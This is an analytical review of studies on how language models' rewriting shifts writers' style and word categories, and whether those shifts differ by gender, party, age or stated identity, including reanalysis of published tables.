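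In van Nuenen's stories, causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" became less frequent (d = −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" became more frequent (d = 0.58). In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "consequently" was 20.6 times as frequent in edited text as in human text, and "notably" was 27.1 times as frequent. Causal connectives can become less frequent overall even when "consequently" becomes much more frequent, because "consequently" is rare. For example, if it rises from 0.1 to 2 uses per 10,000 words while "because" falls from 20 to 15, it becomes 20 times as common, but the two words together become less frequent.

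Abdulhai and colleagues also found that model revisions scored higher on LIWC's "analytic" measure. Despite the name, LIWC calculates this score from grammatical words rather than words about reasoning. Articles and prepositions raise the score, while pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and a few other types lower it. The higher score therefore partly reflects the model's removal of pronouns.

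### First-person and social words

The stories that van Nuenen used came from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken interviews, and averaged 244 words. Each of the three models rewrote every story under three different instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. Van Nuenen then measured 13 markers of style. When the instruction was to improve the story, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. These are the average changes for nine of them:

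| Marker | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text made up of its 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| Vocabulary diversity | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |

The average size of the change across the 13 markers, ignoring direction, was d = 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These changes appear to be several times larger than the typical gender difference in word use, though the comparison is rough because the markers differ.

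The d values in the table are not all on the same scale. For pronouns, contractions and emotion words, van Nuenen divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. For the other markers, the divisor was the standard deviation of the texts themselves. If the originals and rewrites vary equally and correlate at r, the two versions are related like this:

> d (using the spread of texts) = d (using the spread of changes) × √(2 × (1 − r))

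If the correlation were 0.8, the −0.57 for first-person pronouns would become about −0.36. The loss of first-person words is therefore probably smaller, relative to the other changes, than it appears in the table.

Van Nuenen chose the 13 markers from earlier research on style, so the models' agreement on all of them doesn't mean they change every feature of style in the same way. For example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude split them and added about nine.

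In one story, a teenager's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which keeps the emotion word and the pronoun but sounds more composed. The models also used fewer phrases like "I walked" and "I saw" (d = −0.29) and more phrases like "looking back" (d = 0.49), so the narrator of a rewritten story tends to view events from a distance.

Abdulhai and colleagues found a much larger drop in pronouns. When asked for a general revision of the student essays, the models reduced the frequency of pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, while students revising their own work typically changed it by less than 5 percent. The type of text probably explains much of the difference from van Nuenen's 8.6 percent, since it is easier to avoid "I" in an argument about self-driving cars than in a story about a breakup. Abdulhai and colleagues also counted all pronouns, including words like "it".

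LIWC's social category leaves out "I", so neither count matches it. Removing "you" and "us", as in the tenant's email, lowers a text's share of social words, but removing "I" makes the text less personal without lowering that share. The pronoun results suggest that rewriting often removes references to people, but they are little evidence of how it affects words about politeness, helping or conflict.

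### How much changes under a light instruction

Narrower requests reduce these changes only modestly. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent, compared with a 57 to 90 percent increase in adjectives for a general revision. The minimal-edit prompts also included the expert's comments, so they were less restrictive than a request only to fix typos.

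When Van Nuenen replaced "improve" with "rewrite" in the request, the average d barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.16. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced it to 0.76.

Asking a model to correct grammar can have similar effects. In data from Sourati and colleagues, people who reported more personal distress at others' suffering used more affect words, with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation fell to 0.07 when GPT-3.5 rephrased the texts and to 0.06 when it mainly corrected syntax and grammar. With Llama 3, it fell to 0.09 after rephrasing and 0.12 after the grammar request. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked to correct grammar routinely over-correct, making changes that are a matter of taste as well as necessary fixes.

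Models also replace more words than human revisers do. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word at the same rate and rises as those rates differ more. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by claude-haiku, which distorted meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.476. Many by gpt-5-mini scored above 0.7.

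Dedicated writing tools can be gentler. Wang and Spitz (2025), in *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, ran 819 paragraphs through four writing tools and six language models. They measured vocabulary overlap with the Jaccard score:

> Jaccard score = distinct words found in both texts / distinct words found in either

For overlap in distinct words between the original and the rewrite, Grammarly scored 0.90 and Wordtune 0.71, while the other two tools and all six models scored below 0.6. If each text has 100 distinct words, a score of 0.90 means they share about 95, and a score of 0.6 means they share 75. Most of the systems therefore replaced at least a quarter of the vocabulary. One of the researchers accepted every suggestion from the writing tools, so users who reject some would see smaller changes.

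The models also shortened the paragraphs, in one case by nearly 25 percent, which can shift category shares by itself.

Translation shows a similar tendency. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared human and model editors working on draft translations by people. The human editors changed about 52 percent of the segments, while the models changed between 87 and 99 percent.

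Some evidence points to smaller or less uniform changes. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found no single style common to texts that models had edited. Its prompts ranged from fixing spelling to making a text "punchier and more direct", which may well change a text in different ways. Van Nuenen's three instructions, by contrast, were all broad requests to rewrite a story. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, polishing softened 3 to 11 percent of authors' claims, while most of the prompts that mentioned peer review softened 14 to 33 percent. Academic paragraphs are already formal, which may leave a model less to change, and newer models may follow a narrow request better. These two explanations are hard to separate because the studies used different models on different kinds of text.

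### Why models share a rewriting style

One explanation is that language models learn to predict the next word in large collections of text, and they write by choosing among words to which they assign a high probability. Unusual phrases usually have a low probability, so a rewrite tends to replace them with more common ones.

Van Nuenen's results only partly support this explanation. The rewrites were more predictable than the originals when measured with GPT-2, an older model. But predictability rose most for GPT-5.4 (d = 1.18), which changed the style markers least, and rose least for Gemini (d = 0.19), which changed them most. If a preference for likely words were the main cause, we would expect the opposite order. Van Nuenen also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words, and the pattern of changes across the markers stayed almost the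 same.

Another proposed cause is training on people's preferences. After learning to predict text, commercial models are usually trained further to produce responses that people rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a model trained to please raters in general, without knowing what a particular writer wants, might learn to make everything broadly persuasive. That could explain why the models in their study added both emotional language and statistical arguments, but the study did not test this.

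The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Padmakumar and He, described in The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing* (2026). People wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than the others, partly because it gave different people the same phrases, such as "keep up with the news". Essays written with GPT-3 were about as varied as those people wrote alone. Both models predict likely words, so prediction alone can't explain the difference.

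The experiment does not isolate the effect of the ratings, however, because OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on good answers written by people, and those answers could have taught it a common style. The participants also wrote new essays with a model's suggestions rather than having a model rewrite existing text. The experiment measured how similar the essays were, not how emotional or certain they sounded.

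A request to rewrite may also lead models to imitate the edited and professional prose that is common in their training data. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, studied two older systems that reword documents to hide who wrote them. Neither system depends on training from human ratings, but both reduced personal pronouns and direct questions, two features of the tenant's "Can you please help?" The systems add randomness to protect privacy, which could account for some of the loss. But one of them is a GPT-2 model trained on a collection of paraphrases, and its output still differed in style from the original even when little randomness was added. Arnold attributes this to the narrow range of styles in the paraphrases. If that is right, a model can acquire an impersonal rewriting style from examples alone.

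Comparisons between models from the same company also suggest that training matters. Given the same peer-review prompt, GPT-4o softened 15 percent of authors' claims and GPT-6-astra softened 38 percent, although Liao and colleagues ran the newer model with more reasoning, which may have contributed. A cleaner test would give the same drafts to a single model after each stage of its training: after it learns to predict text, after it sees examples of good answers, and after people's ratings shape its responses. Van Nuenen tested finished commercial models, as did Abdulhai and colleagues, so their results combine the effects of all these stages.

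## Gender, political affiliation and age: word use before and after rewriting

Three papers report how often different groups used LIWC's word categories before and after a language model rewrote their texts. Two analyze the same speeches by members of the US Congress, and the third analyzes scientific abstracts. None of them tests whether the change differed between groups, but their published tables contain enough data to estimate the difference. Word use usually changed by similar amounts in the two groups being compared. The clearest exception is cognitive words in the speeches.

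### The speeches and the models

Sourati and colleagues published *Secret Keepers* in 2024 and *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The later paper reports many of the same comparisons in more detail.

For gender, party and age, both papers use floor speeches by the same 710 members of Congress. The researchers took each member's longest speeches, up to about 4,000 words in total. They balanced the sample between women and men, between Democrats and Republicans, and across four age groups from 27–40 to over 70. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and a Llama model then rewrote the speeches, once when asked to rephrase them and once when asked for the best syntax and grammar.

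Most of the averages in the two papers are identical, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first. The Llama figures also match, although the model is named Llama 2 in the 2024 paper and Llama 3 in the 2026 paper, so one of the names is probably wrong.

These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-3.5 and Llama slightly raised the share of "I" when asked to rephrase the speeches, whereas the 2026 models that van Nuenen tested cut first-person pronouns.

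The speeches also differ greatly from a tenant's email. Members speak for the public record, staff often draft the text, and the chamber has its own conventions of address. Given Newman and colleagues' findings on constrained writing, the gaps before rewriting may be smaller here than in everyday writing.

### Women's and men's speeches

The table shows how word use changed when GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches. Cognitive words are a broad LIWC category that includes insight, cause, certitude and tentative words, and words of contrast such as "but" and "not". Shares are percentages of all words, and the last column is the change for women minus the change for men.

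| Category | Women's share | Men's share | Women's shift | Men's shift | Difference in shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 8.26 → 6.69 | 7.51 → 6.14 | −1.57 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Cognitive | 9.33 → 8.02 | 9.50 → 8.52 | −1.31 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| Tentative | 1.30 → 0.80 | 1.41 → 0.91 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Affect | 4.78 → 5.96 | 4.62 → 5.70 | +1.18 | +1.08 | +0.10 |
| Negative emotion | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.25 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
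| Anxiety | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.06 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Sourati and colleagues give the averages to two decimal places, so the last column could be off by up to 0.02.

After rewriting, both women's and men's texts had smaller shares of social, cognitive and tentative words and a larger share of affect words. Women started with more social words and lost slightly more of them, as would be expected if rewriting narrows differences between groups. With Gemini, however, women and men lost nearly the same amount. Women's share of social words fell from 8.26 to 7.01 percent and men's from 7.51 to 6.27 percent, so the gap barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74 percentage points.

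The table below shows women's shift minus men's for all three models and both requests. The second column is the original gap, women's share minus men's.

| Category | Gap before | Gemini, rephrase | GPT-3.5, rephrase | Llama, rephrase | Gemini, grammar | GPT-3.5, grammar | Llama, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | +0.75 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.21 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
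| Tentative | −0.11 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Affect | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Negative emotion | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The two papers differ on whether rewriting raised or lowered the share of social words. In the 2024 paper, rephrasing by GPT-3.5 raised women's share from 11.5 to 11.6 percent and men's from 10.8 to 11.0. In the 2026 paper, both groups' shares fell. Both papers use the same speeches, so the researchers probably counted different word lists. Each paper merges two versions of LIWC, and each version has its own social category. The gap between women and men is similar in both papers, at 0.7 percentage points before rewriting and between 0.5 and 0.8 afterwards. For social words, the gender comparison is therefore more robust than the average shift.

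### Cognitive words

Men used slightly more cognitive words than women before rewriting, and their texts lost fewer of them in all six comparisons. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the texts, the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.50 points, according to the paper's figures.

The original gap is less certain than the 2026 paper indicates. Its table gives p = 0.040 for a t-statistic of 1.65, but with 710 speakers that t-statistic corresponds to a p of about 0.10. The confidence interval in the same cell runs from 0.15 to 0.21, while the t-statistic implies a range from −0.03 to 0.39. At least seven cells in the gender table have this problem. Each gives p = 0.040 with a t-statistic between 1.65 and 1.92 in absolute value, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

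To test whether the gap really grew, we would need the correlation between speakers' original and rewritten shares. If it were 0.5, the GPT-3.5 difference in shifts would have a t of about 2.8. At 0.8, t would be about 4.4. The correlations that Pervez and Titus report for cognitive categories in rewritten abstracts are mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, so the growth is probably more than chance. But this is the largest of 54 comparisons in the gender table, and a Bonferroni correction would require a t of about 3.3, which this result would reach only if the correlation were roughly 0.65 or higher. The agreement among the six comparisons adds less evidence than six independent results would, because all six start from the same originals and share any chance error in them.

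If the growth is real, a general widening of the differences between speeches can explain only a small part of it. In the compression equation, such widening means a slope b above 1. But b cannot exceed the ratio of the spread after rewriting to the spread before, and the spread of cognitive shares grew by only about 10 percent. Widening could therefore have raised a gap of 0.18 to only about 0.20, and the other 0.30 would have to come from the group term c.

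That term could reflect the speeches' topics or eras, since a model may rewrite prose from 1900 differently than prose from 2010. The tables can't show which features of the speeches affected the models' rewriting.

The tables also don't show which cognitive words account for the change. Tentative words don't explain it, since GPT-3.5 reduced them by half a point in each group.

### Did rewriting erase the gender difference in negative emotion?

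Sourati and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 "largely erased" the link between gender and negative-emotion words. They report that women used more of these words in the original speeches (Cohen's d = 0.25, p = 0.001). After rephrasing, d was 0.09 and p was 0.230.

But the averages in their table hardly support this. Women's share fell from 0.30 to 0.27 percent and men's from 0.28 to 0.25 percent, so the rounded gap was 0.02 percentage points, or less than one word in 4,000, both before and after rewriting.

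Since d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, d could shrink while the gap stayed the same if the speeches became more varied. Before rewriting, a gap of 0.02 and a d of 0.25 imply a standard deviation of 0.08. After rewriting, the same calculation gives 0.22, so the standard deviation would have had to nearly triple.

The paper's table for political parties covers the same speeches, so it can be used to check the gender table. Its confidence interval for negative emotion implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 in the originals, twice the figure from the gender table. Dividing the speakers by party rather than gender can't change the spread that much. With a standard deviation of 0.17, the original gender difference would have a d of about 0.12 and a t of about 1.6, which isn't significant. The most likely explanation is an error in the original gender result. If so, the original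 speeches showed no clear link between gender and negative emotion for rewriting to erase, and rewriting lowered d from about 0.12 to 0.09.

Other evidence suggests that differences in the use of negative-emotion words can persist after rewriting. In 2,348 student essays, more neurotic writers used more of these words, with a correlation of 0.190 in the originals and 0.199 after rewriting.

The two papers also differ on anxiety words. The 2024 paper concludes that only Gemini's rephrasing preserved the gender difference, while the 2026 paper marks it as preserved in GPT-3.5's rephrasing too. Both papers report the same averages after GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches, 0.08 percent for women and 0.06 percent for men. The 2024 paper used a stricter significance threshold, which probably explains the disagreement.

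### Democrats and Republicans

Republicans used more certitude words than Democrats in the original speeches, and all three models removed more than half of these words from both parties' speeches when asked to rephrase them. The last column of the table is Democrats' shift minus Republicans' shift.

| Category and model | Democrats' share | Republicans' share | Democrats' shift | Republicans' shift | Difference in shifts |
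|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certitude, Gemini | 0.49 → 0.22 | 0.56 → 0.24 | −0.27 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
| Certitude, GPT-3.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.24 | −0.28 | −0.32 | +0.04 |
| Certitude, Llama | 0.49 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.27 | −0.26 | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| Cognitive, Gemini | 9.28 → 8.32 | 9.58 → 8.77 | −0.96 | −0.81 | −0.15 |
| Cognitive, GPT-3.5 | 9.28 → 8.08 | 9.58 → 8.54 | −1.20 | −1.04 | −0.16 |
| Cognitive, Llama | 9.28 → 8.87 | 9.58 → 9.43 | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.26 |

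A typical Republican used about 22 certitude words per 4,000 words of original speech, and a typical Democrat used about 20. After GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches, the rates fell to about 10 and 8 per 4,000 words. The Republican rate fell more in percentage points, but both rates fell by 57 percent.

The models removed fewer certitude words when asked to improve grammar, and the amount varied by model. Gemini reduced the share of certitude words by 12 percent for Democrats and 14 percent for Republicans. GPT-3.5, an older model, reduced it by about 45 percent for both groups.

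The rewrites cut certitude words such as "really", but they also cut tentative words such as "maybe" by roughly a third, so the speeches may not sound less certain.

Rephrasing narrowed the gap between parties more clearly for adverbs. Adverbs originally made up 3.71 percent of Republicans' words and 3.41 percent of Democrats', and Gemini's rephrasing lowered these to 2.07 and 1.98 percent. Republicans' rate fell more, so the gap shrank from about 0.30 to 0.09 points. The effect on negative emotion words depended on the model. Democrats originally used slightly more of them, 0.31 percent compared with 0.27 percent for Republicans. Llama's rephrasing brought both parties to 0.25 percent, while Gemini's left the gap at about its original size.

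Cognitive words again showed the opposite pattern. Republicans' speeches had more of them before rewriting and lost fewer in all six comparisons, so the gap grew from 0.30 points to between 0.34 and 0.56. These are the same speeches as in the gender comparison, so the two results aren't independent, but this one does suggest that the way these models handled cognitive words in the speeches tended to widen existing differences.

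### Age

For age, Sourati and colleagues report correlations instead of group averages. A negative correlation means that older members used fewer words of that kind.

| Category | Original | Rephrase (Gemini, GPT-3.5, Llama) | Grammar (Gemini, GPT-3.5, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words | −0.07 | −0.16, −0.10, −0.12 | −0.06, −0.12, −0.07 |
| Cognitive words | −0.06 | −0.13, −0.11, −0.11 | −0.08, −0.15, −0.10 |

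The link between age and cognitive words grew in every comparison, as did the gender and party gaps. The link between age and "we" words grew in four of the six comparisons.

The papers also disagree about age in the original texts. The 2024 paper found none of the expected associations with age before rewriting, but some appeared afterwards. Both papers give a correlation of −0.07 between age and the use of "we" in the originals, but the 2026 paper reports it as significant, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to −0.03. With 710 people, the interval should run from about −0.14 to just above zero, so the 2024 paper's conclusion is safer.

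By contrast, older members used fewer words about the future in the originals (r = −0.09), and after rewriting the correlation was −0.037. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists this correlation among the patterns that rewriting weakened, and the link between gender and social words among those that remained.

Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.16, means that age accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation between speakers. A correlation can also strengthen either because older and younger speakers' word use became less alike or because rewriting removed other differences between speeches that had obscured the link with age, so a stronger correlation alone doesn't show that rewriting shifted the word use of older and younger speakers differently.

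### Women's and men's scientific abstracts

Pervez and Titus tested newer, though now also old, models on a different kind of writing, research abstracts. They gave Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large the 1,364 abstracts whose authors' names all pointed to the same gender. They asked each model to imagine being an author and researcher and rewrite the abstract. The prompt did not name the real authors, so any gender pattern in the rewrites must come from the text itself, including its subject. The study did not adjust for possible differences in the fields women and men work in.

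The paper's table gives t-statistics for the gender gap before and after rewriting, but not the averages. The paper mistakenly treats these statistics as ratios. With 946 abstracts by men and 418 by women, multiplying t by 0.059 gives Cohen's d. The gender gap in politeness was about 0.33 standard deviations before rewriting and between 0.17 and 0.24 after.

The paper also compares which gaps are significant before and after, without testing whether they changed. Because it reports how closely original and rewritten scores correlate for each category, we can approximate the missing test:

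> t for the difference in shifts ≈ (t after − t before) / √(2 × (1 − r))

Here r is that correlation. For curiosity words with Claude, the result is (3.75 − 1.06) / √(2 × 0.26), or about 3.7. The test measures both gaps in standard deviations, so a gap can appear to grow because the abstracts became more alike in other ways. The correlations come from all 3,390 abstracts, with both genders included.

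Positive t-statistics in the table mean that men used more of the category. The estimated t for the difference in shifts is in brackets.

| Category | Originals | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 3.82 | 6.20 (+2.3) | 4.71 (+0.9) | 5.64 (+1.9) |
| Positive tone | 3.88 | 2.21 (−2.1) | 2.04 (−2.3) | 2.01 (−2.3) |
| Politeness | 5.70 | 3.70 (−2.4) | 4.10 (−1.9) | 2.82 (−3.3) |
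| Curiosity | 1.06 | 3.75 (+3.7) | 2.60 (+2.4) | 2.66 (+2.5) |
| Achievement | −0.78 | −3.22 (−2.9) | −2.15 (−1.6) | −2.67 (−2.3) |
| Cause | −2.27 | −0.51 (+2.3) | −1.56 (+1.0) | −1.38 (+1.1) |

The original abstracts showed little gender difference in curiosity or achievement words. In the rewrites, men's abstracts had more curiosity words and women's had more achievement words. The gender difference in politeness shrank.

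Pervez and Titus conclude that models can magnify the gender gap in positivity. The gap did widen for words naming positive emotions, most clearly with Claude, but it shrank with all three models for positive tone, LIWC's broader list of positive words. Whether rewriting appears to widen or narrow the gap therefore depends on which list a study uses.

Cause words are an example of why the missing test matters. Women used significantly more of them in the originals, and the gap was not significant in any model's rewrites. But only Claude's change is large enough to distinguish from chance, so the gap may not have changed with Gemini and Mistral.

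Across all the categories and models, about a quarter of nearly 100 estimated t-statistics exceed 1.96 in absolute value. We would expect about 5 percent if rewriting had treated the two sets of abstracts alike. The comparisons overlap because the categories share words and the models rewrote the same abstracts, so the excess is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it seems. Some of the unequal shifts are still probably real, but it is harder to say which, because only curiosity with Claude and politeness with Mistral would survive a Bonferroni correction for the 33 categories.

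### Later studies and other groups

These papers don't compare writers by race or class. Some newer research is relevant to group differences but measures somewhat different things. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) had models rewrite academic abstracts and measured how well a classifier could then identify the author's native language. Accuracy fell overall, but the classifier recognized more of the American English abstracts after rewriting and fewer of those by Chinese speakers. This is evidence that rewriting changed some features of the writing unequally across groups, but it doesn't show whether emotional, cognitive or social words were among them.

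*It's How You Ask* (2026) comes closer to separating style from subject. The researchers took real chatbot requests, such as for help with emails and job applications, and reworded them in styles associated with women or with men. This shows how a model responds to the style of a request rather than how it revises a draft, but the same method could work for drafts. A researcher could write one complaint in both styles, ask a model to polish each, and see whether the rewrites converge. Keeping the content constant is difficult, though. When three annotators judged whether the reworded requests still described the same task, their agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement).

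*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) varied the student attributes in a prompt while keeping the essays the same, but the models wrote feedback on the essays instead of rewriting them.

### How unequal the shifts are

When GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches, women's and men's word use changed in the same direction, and the average change was several times larger than the difference between the groups. Social words fell by an average of 1.47 points, and the two groups' losses differed by 0.20. Affect words rose by an average of 1.13 points, with a difference of 0.10. The groups diverged most on cognitive words, which fell by an average of 1.15 points, with a difference of 0.33. In a 200-word email, 0.33 points would amount to about two-thirds of a word.

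The study could easily have missed small differences. With about 355 women and 355 men, it would reliably detect a difference in shifts only above about 0.13 standard deviations, if original and rewritten shares correlated at 0.8. For social words that is roughly 0.28 percentage points, more than any of the six differences found. Women may really have lost more social words than men, or the same amount.

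The direction of the unequal shifts also depends on the kind of text. In the speeches, men used slightly more cognitive words, and rewriting widened that gap. In the abstracts, women used more insight and cause words, and rewriting left the insight gap about the same size and, if anything, narrowed the cause gap. There is reasonable evidence that old models changed some categories more for one gender than for the other, but little sign of a general rule about which gender's words change more.

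## Whether models rewrite differently when they are told who the writer is

A model that treats every text alike can still change two groups' words by different amounts, because the groups' texts differ to begin with. A model can also respond to the writer's identity, for example by softening a complaint because it is signed "Emily". Sourati and colleagues and Pervez and Titus didn't tell the models who the authors were, so their studies of speeches and abstracts can't show whether models respond this way. Isolating that response requires an identity-swap test, which keeps the text the same and changes only the stated writer.

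No published experiment seems to have varied the writer's name or stated gender, race, age or disability in a rewriting task and compared the results by word category. In the closest studies, researchers changed the stated identity while a model gave feedback, answered questions or wrote something new. An explicit identity label often changed the model's wording noticeably, but a name alone usually had little effect.

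### How a writer's identity reaches a model

The most obvious source of information about the writer is the draft itself, which may end with a signature or include a phrase like "as a single father". A user may also state a role in the request. Some chatbots store personal details between conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, reports that in 2024 ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15 percent of their chats. Users could also write a profile of themselves, called custom instructions, which might mention their religion, age or disability.

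Dialect and topic can suggest an identity that the writer never states. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for advice on universities and neighborhoods. When users stated their race, the models recommended places with more people of that race, but recommendations for White users barely changed. Mentioning something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities, had a smaller but consistent effect. The effect of dialect was minimal and only occasionally significant.

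Drafts contain the same cues about the writer's identity as requests for neighborhood recommendations, although rewording a complaint is a very different task. An identity-swap test can cover signatures, stated roles and stored memories, but not dialect or topic, because changing either of those changes the draft.

### Feedback on identical essays

The most detailed evidence on explicit labels comes from *Marked Pedagogies*. The researchers gave 600 eighth-grade essays to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models and asked for a teacher's comments. They added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is female", or left the student undescribed. For each label, they found the 20 words that most distinguished its comments from those written under a comparison label or no label.

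The table lists some of those words. The last two columns show the percentage of comment words that came from each list of 20, excluding common function words and words about the essay topic.

| Label | Compared with | Some of the distinctive words | Share with no label | Increase with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | love, empathy, respectful, appreciate | 6.1 | +0.6 |
| Black | White | great, powerful, personal, systemic | 1.0 | +1.9 |
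| Hispanic | White | English, formal, family, cultural | 1.7 | +2.0 |
| Asian | White | culture, respect, academic, polished | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| Learning disability | No label | help, great, shorter, simpler | 3.3 | +3.3 |
| English language learner | No label | spelling, vocabulary, tense, mistake | 4.9 | +3.8 |

Comments to students labeled male or White focused more on evidence and argument. Labeling a student White also raised the share of words from the "Black" list by 0.35 points compared with no label, so mentioning any race added some identity-related language.

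The increases in the table are probably too large. The researchers chose words that were more common under a label, then measured the increase in the same comments, so words chosen partly by chance inflate the result. Requiring a word to stand out in more than one model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. Only 24 to 38 percent of their words matched between essays about community service and essays about a landform on Mars, compared with 63 to 72 percent for labels about achievement, learning needs or motivation.

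The effect is probably larger in feedback than it would be in rewriting. The models were told to write comments that would "best address the student's needs", which encourages them to use whatever they know about the student. Feedback is also in the teacher's voice, so it can include comments such as "I love your confidence", whereas a rewrite has to stay in the writer's voice. Still, the study shows that these models changed their emotional and social wording in response to a single sentence about the student, even though the essay was the same.

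### Names alone

In a much larger test of names, Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million real requests to ChatGPT and generated responses as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name associated with one of four racial groups. They then used GPT-4o to compare pairs of responses, with the names hidden, and judge whether the difference fitted a harmful stereotype.

Responses vary from one run to the next, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotyped pairs, which leaves zero in this example.

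The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent on a random sample of requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in response quality. In a separate test of profiles such as "I have a visual impairment. I live in Canada", hearing and vision impairments mostly had small effects, and the main exception was career advice.

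The study's 66 tasks included rewriting text professionally, paraphrasing and checking grammar, but the researchers looked for stereotypes and general differences in style rather than counting words by category. Of the tasks with detailed results, reviewing legal documents is the closest to rewriting. For that task, GPT-4o judged GPT-4o-mini's response to the female name less formal and more conversational in 52.4 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This may overstate what a reader would notice, because GPT-4o's judgments of style agreed only loosely with people's, with a correlation of 0.48 for "uses simpler language".

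Harmful stereotype ratings were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's stored memory as when it came from custom instructions. This may be because OpenAI prefaced custom instructions with a message that the profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests.

Later studies also found weak effects of names. *It's How You Ask* took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a typically female or male name. The name didn't significantly affect the text's length, complexity or number of hedges, such as "maybe". Most of the requests were for new text, though some were for revisions or edits. The test was also imprecise. In one comparison, emails averaged 193 words with women's names and 210 with men's, but the overall effect on length wasn't significant.

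The phrasing of the request had a clearer effect. When the researchers added features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges, "we" and tag questions like "isn't it?", the models produced plainer text. The paper calls the effects of phrasing large, but in the experiment with names, the reading level of job applications differed by less than half a school grade. The paper also suggests that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender, but a model could equally respond to a hesitant request with plainer text without inferring anything about the writer.

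*Marked Pedagogies* also tested names in place of explicit labels and found smaller, less consistent effects. But it measured them with word lists built using the explicit labels, so it would have missed any words that appeared only when names were used.

### Reference letters and room for invention

Earlier work found larger gender differences when models wrote about someone else. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) swapped the names and genders in Wikipedia biographies and asked ChatGPT and a smaller model, Alpaca, to turn them into reference letters. A classifier labeled each sentence "agentic" (about leading, achieving or asserting oneself) or "communal" (about helping and getting along with others). Letters for men had a higher share of agentic sentences, with a t-statistic of 10.47 for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's 6,028 letters were split evenly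 between women and men, Cohen's d is about 0.27, which is modest but larger than most gender differences in people's own word use.

In one pair of letters generated from the same biography, the woman's letter praised her "kindness and willingness to help others", while the man's predicted that his experience would let him thrive in any kitchen. The classifier adds some uncertainty because ChatGPT wrote its training examples. If those examples tended to pair "he" with leadership, the classifier might score the same sentence differently depending on the pronoun.

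In the reference letters ChatGPT wrote for women, sentences that the biography didn't support were even less agentic than the letter as a whole. This matters for rewriting because some tasks give a model more room to invent than others. Reference letters give it plenty, as do stories, the task on which Eloundou and colleagues found the most stereotypes, but a request to polish an email gives it much less. We should therefore expect a stated identity to affect rewriting less than it affects letters, and to affect "make this more persuasive" more than "fix the typos".

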